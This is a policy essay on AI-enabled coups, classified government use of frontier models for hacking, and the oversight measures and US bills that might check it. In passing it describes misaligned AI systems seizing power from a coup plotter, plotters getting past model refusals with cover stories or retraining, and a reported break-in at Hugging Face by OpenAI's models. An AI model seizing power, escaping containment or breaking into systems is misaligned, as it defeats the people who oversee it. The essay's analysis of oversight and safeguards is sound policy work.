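AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI, which suggests the objection that breaking into a defence ministry's network doesn't make a battalion obey. Someone still has to hold the streets and the television station, and no published cyber test measures whether a model can do that. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about systems much more powerful than a tool for finding software flaws, and about armies that have automated far more of their work. They would reply that rules have to exist before then, since a group that already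 controls such systems could block new rules.

Competition is another obstacle. Several companies build leading models, and downloadable ones follow within months, so a government might not remain the only user of such capabilities for long. This is reassuring in normal times, but a coup may need only days, and a government can interrupt its rivals' supply. In June, one directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

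A model might also refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to do this, including the versions they supply to governments. But a plotter rarely tells the model about the coup. He would ask it to "secure" a broadcaster against an imaginary foreign attack, and a model that refuses few cyber requests would have little basis for refusing this one.

One argument in the discussion below the post on the forum LessWrong is that if AI systems took over a country for somebody and then handed that person the power, this would at least be evidence that the systems do as they are told. A commenter replied that anyone attempting such a coup would probably "make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power", because the plotter would have to trust the AI and would have few people left to control it. This seems right, since a plotter would also have strong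 reasons to supervise the AI less carefully.

A sudden AI-enabled coup remains the worst of these dangers and the least likely in the near future. Power can also be concentrated more slowly, through abuses that have precedents. In the 1960s, the FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him a recording with a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. A president who wanted to damage rivals this way today would need fewer willing agents, because AI could do some of the work.

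### Why the usual checks are weaker

Companies normally challenge a government decision by showing that officials misapplied the rules, which is hard to do when the tests and threshold are classified. The Next Web points out that the pre-release review therefore restricts companies in a way they cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

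People under surveillance have an even harder time in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected their messages. The targets of a classified hacking operation would usually have the same problem.

The developer could provide useful evidence of how a government uses its model, but it may be unable to monitor use on a classified network. Anthropic therefore could not check whether the Department of War kept to the ban on mass surveillance.

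The remaining check is the NSA itself, but it helps test new models while also defending networks and breaking into them. Its director decides which models are "covered", and therefore which ones the government should see first, even though the NSA could gain more than any other agency from having a model before everyone else.

### The case for keeping the skills together

Few people can judge whether an exploit would work against a real, well-defended target, and many of the Americans with that skill work for the NSA. Its hackers know which techniques succeed, and its intelligence shows what foreign hackers are trying. Tests of a model's hacking ability would be worse if the NSA shared none of this with the testers. Putting the testing in one agency also means fewer copies of a dangerous model for someone to steal.

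The White House has debated how large a role intelligence agencies should have in evaluating AI models. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that in May the National Cyber Director proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Meanwhile, CAISI took down its web page about new agreements with developers because of White House "sensitivity". Uren wants the government to use the intelligence agencies' expertise without letting them control the assessment of models, because AI also raises questions about biology, chemistry and the economy, areas where he says the NSA has no special knowledge.

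For a purely cyber threshold, the NSA has the expertise the government needs, so the better objection to its role is the conflict of interest. A sensible compromise would let NSA staff help design and run the tests while an official outside the agency made the decision. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further by setting up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, as Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports. The department already runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets, so it knows how to test dangerous things in private.

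Similar arguments have come up about the NSA. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive side into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016 so that they could learn from each other. In 2019 it set up a cybersecurity directorate, partly because outsiders found it hard to see who was in charge of defence.

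### What each remedy would catch

| Remedy | Who could apply it | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate defensive and offensive users | The president, Congress or the Secretary of War | Attacks run from an account meant for defence | Misuse by the offensive team |
| Tamper-proof logs | The agency or whoever hosts the model | Private misuse and deleted records | Work on a copy that keeps no log |
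| Inspectors general | Congress, which creates and funds them | Rule-breaking by staff and managers | Abuse that the president wants to protect |
| Court approval | Congress, by passing a law | Spying on named Americans without good evidence | Most operations abroad |
| Reports to Congress | Congress | Large programmes and repeated violations | Whatever the agency leaves out |
| Contract limits | The developer | Forbidden uses that the developer can see | Use on classified networks |
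| Published totals | The Director of National Intelligence or Congress | Sudden growth in use | Individual cases |

Giving defensive and offensive teams separate accounts would be easier than splitting the NSA. The defensive account would reach only the government's own systems. Anyone who needed to move a finding from one team to the other would have to ask a third office, which would record the reason. The offensive team could still abuse its own account, so the main benefit would be to help ensure that access provided under defensive contracts is used only for defense.

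A tamper-proof log links its entries so that nobody can change one without detection. The computer joins each new entry *x<sub>i</sub>* to the fingerprint of everything before it, *h<sub>i−1</sub>*, and calculates a new fingerprint *h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>i−1</sub>*, *x<sub>i</sub>*), where *H* is a cryptographic hash function. Changing or deleting any old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the agency sends the latest fingerprint to an outside office every night, it can't rewrite the previous day's log without that office noticing. The office can't use the log to detect requests that the computer never recorded, so the model should be unable to run when logging is off.

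Somebody also has to read the log. Suppose an employee makes 12 improper requests and auditors check 1 percent of all requests at random. The chance that they check at least one of the 12 is 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11 percent. If they check 10 percent of requests, the chance rises to 72 percent. Automated screening could raise it further, for example by comparing targets with the relatives and partners that employees declare for their security clearances.

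Inspectors general can follow up on entries in the log, and the NSA's inspector general compiled the list of 12 cases. But they depend on the president's tolerance. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Judges are harder to remove, but what they can catch depends on what they have to approve. Under Section 702, the court approves the rules for a whole programme once a year, and it learned about the FBI's improper searches only after they had happened. Requiring a warrant for each search of an American would stop more abuse but slow investigations. One reasonable rule would require a court order before an agency uses a model to enter any device in the United States without its owner's consent, except in emergencies, which a judge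 would review within days.

The Department of War already has to tell the armed services committees about sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, but that rule doesn't cover the NSA's spying. Congress could also require regular counts of the people who hold permissive access, the operations in which they used a model, and the violations that auditors confirmed. The government could publish most of these totals without revealing a target. Published Section 702 figures let the public see the FBI's problem and, later, that its changes had helped. The government publishes too little about the equities process for a similar check.

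Contract limits on how a government uses a model look weaker than refusals trained into the model, because a developer can't stop misuse it can't see. A trained refusal stays in the model even on a classified network. It won't stop someone with a plausible cover story or the skill to retrain the model, but it makes a crude order to spy on journalists a little harder to carry out.

None of these remedies protects a company from losing access because it displeased the president. To prevent this, officials would have to publish the criteria for choosing early users and give rejected applicants written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the White House. If the reasons are classified, a judge could read them in private.

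### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in July. It is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It grew out of a 269-page draft that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

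Anthropic has circulated a competing draft. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the text that Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Both proposals address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department and must be independent of the AI industry | Register with the Commerce Department; no licence or set standards |
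| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| How the court decides | Reviews a final order and can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question itself, without deferring to the department |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, along with state powers to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

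*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects safety advocates' objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model does to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. However, he thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

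The critics also saw a retreat from Anthropic's position in June, when it called on Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). After the bill leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". The company will revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026).

Most of these objections concern a government that is too slow to stop a dangerous model, and they are persuasive, but a government can also stop a model for bad reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and no court could review that order in the meantime unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. An administration hostile to a company could do it a lot of damage in that time. Anthropic's requirement that the government go to court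 first would prevent this, but it would cause delay in a real emergency. Allowing an immediate suspension but putting it before a judge within a few days would reduce both risks.

The FRONTIER Act has one strong protection for developers. Its emergency orders would be the only lawful way for anyone in the government, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction made on that ground. This clause might have covered the June export directive, but officials could avoid it by giving another reason, such as distrust of a supplier. The clause would also do little about an informal request like the one that held back GPT-5.6 Sol, because a company afraid to refuse the request would probably be afraid to sue as well.

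The bill does much less about the government's own use. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so evaluators would not have to assess the danger from an authorised NSA operation. A developer that supplied a model confidentially for national security could delay its public safety report until it released the model more widely, but the Commerce Department would still get a copy. Notices about emergency orders would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, but not the intelligence committees. States would keep the power to regulate their own agencies' use of AI, so a state could require its own police to keep logs and get warrants.

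*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The paper argues that the law should cover non-public models, which often have fewer safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would improve reporting by requiring developers to report a stolen model or a loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not it caused harm. But the 72 hours would start when the developer learns of the incident, and a developer may never learn what happened on a classified network.

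Neither proposal is close to becoming law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that insiders thought only a third bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing, could pass before 2027. An investigation may come sooner. House Democrats have been planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. They won the House in November and can create the committee in January. Without a new law, it could demand the unpublished review framework and the list of companies that officials approved for early access.
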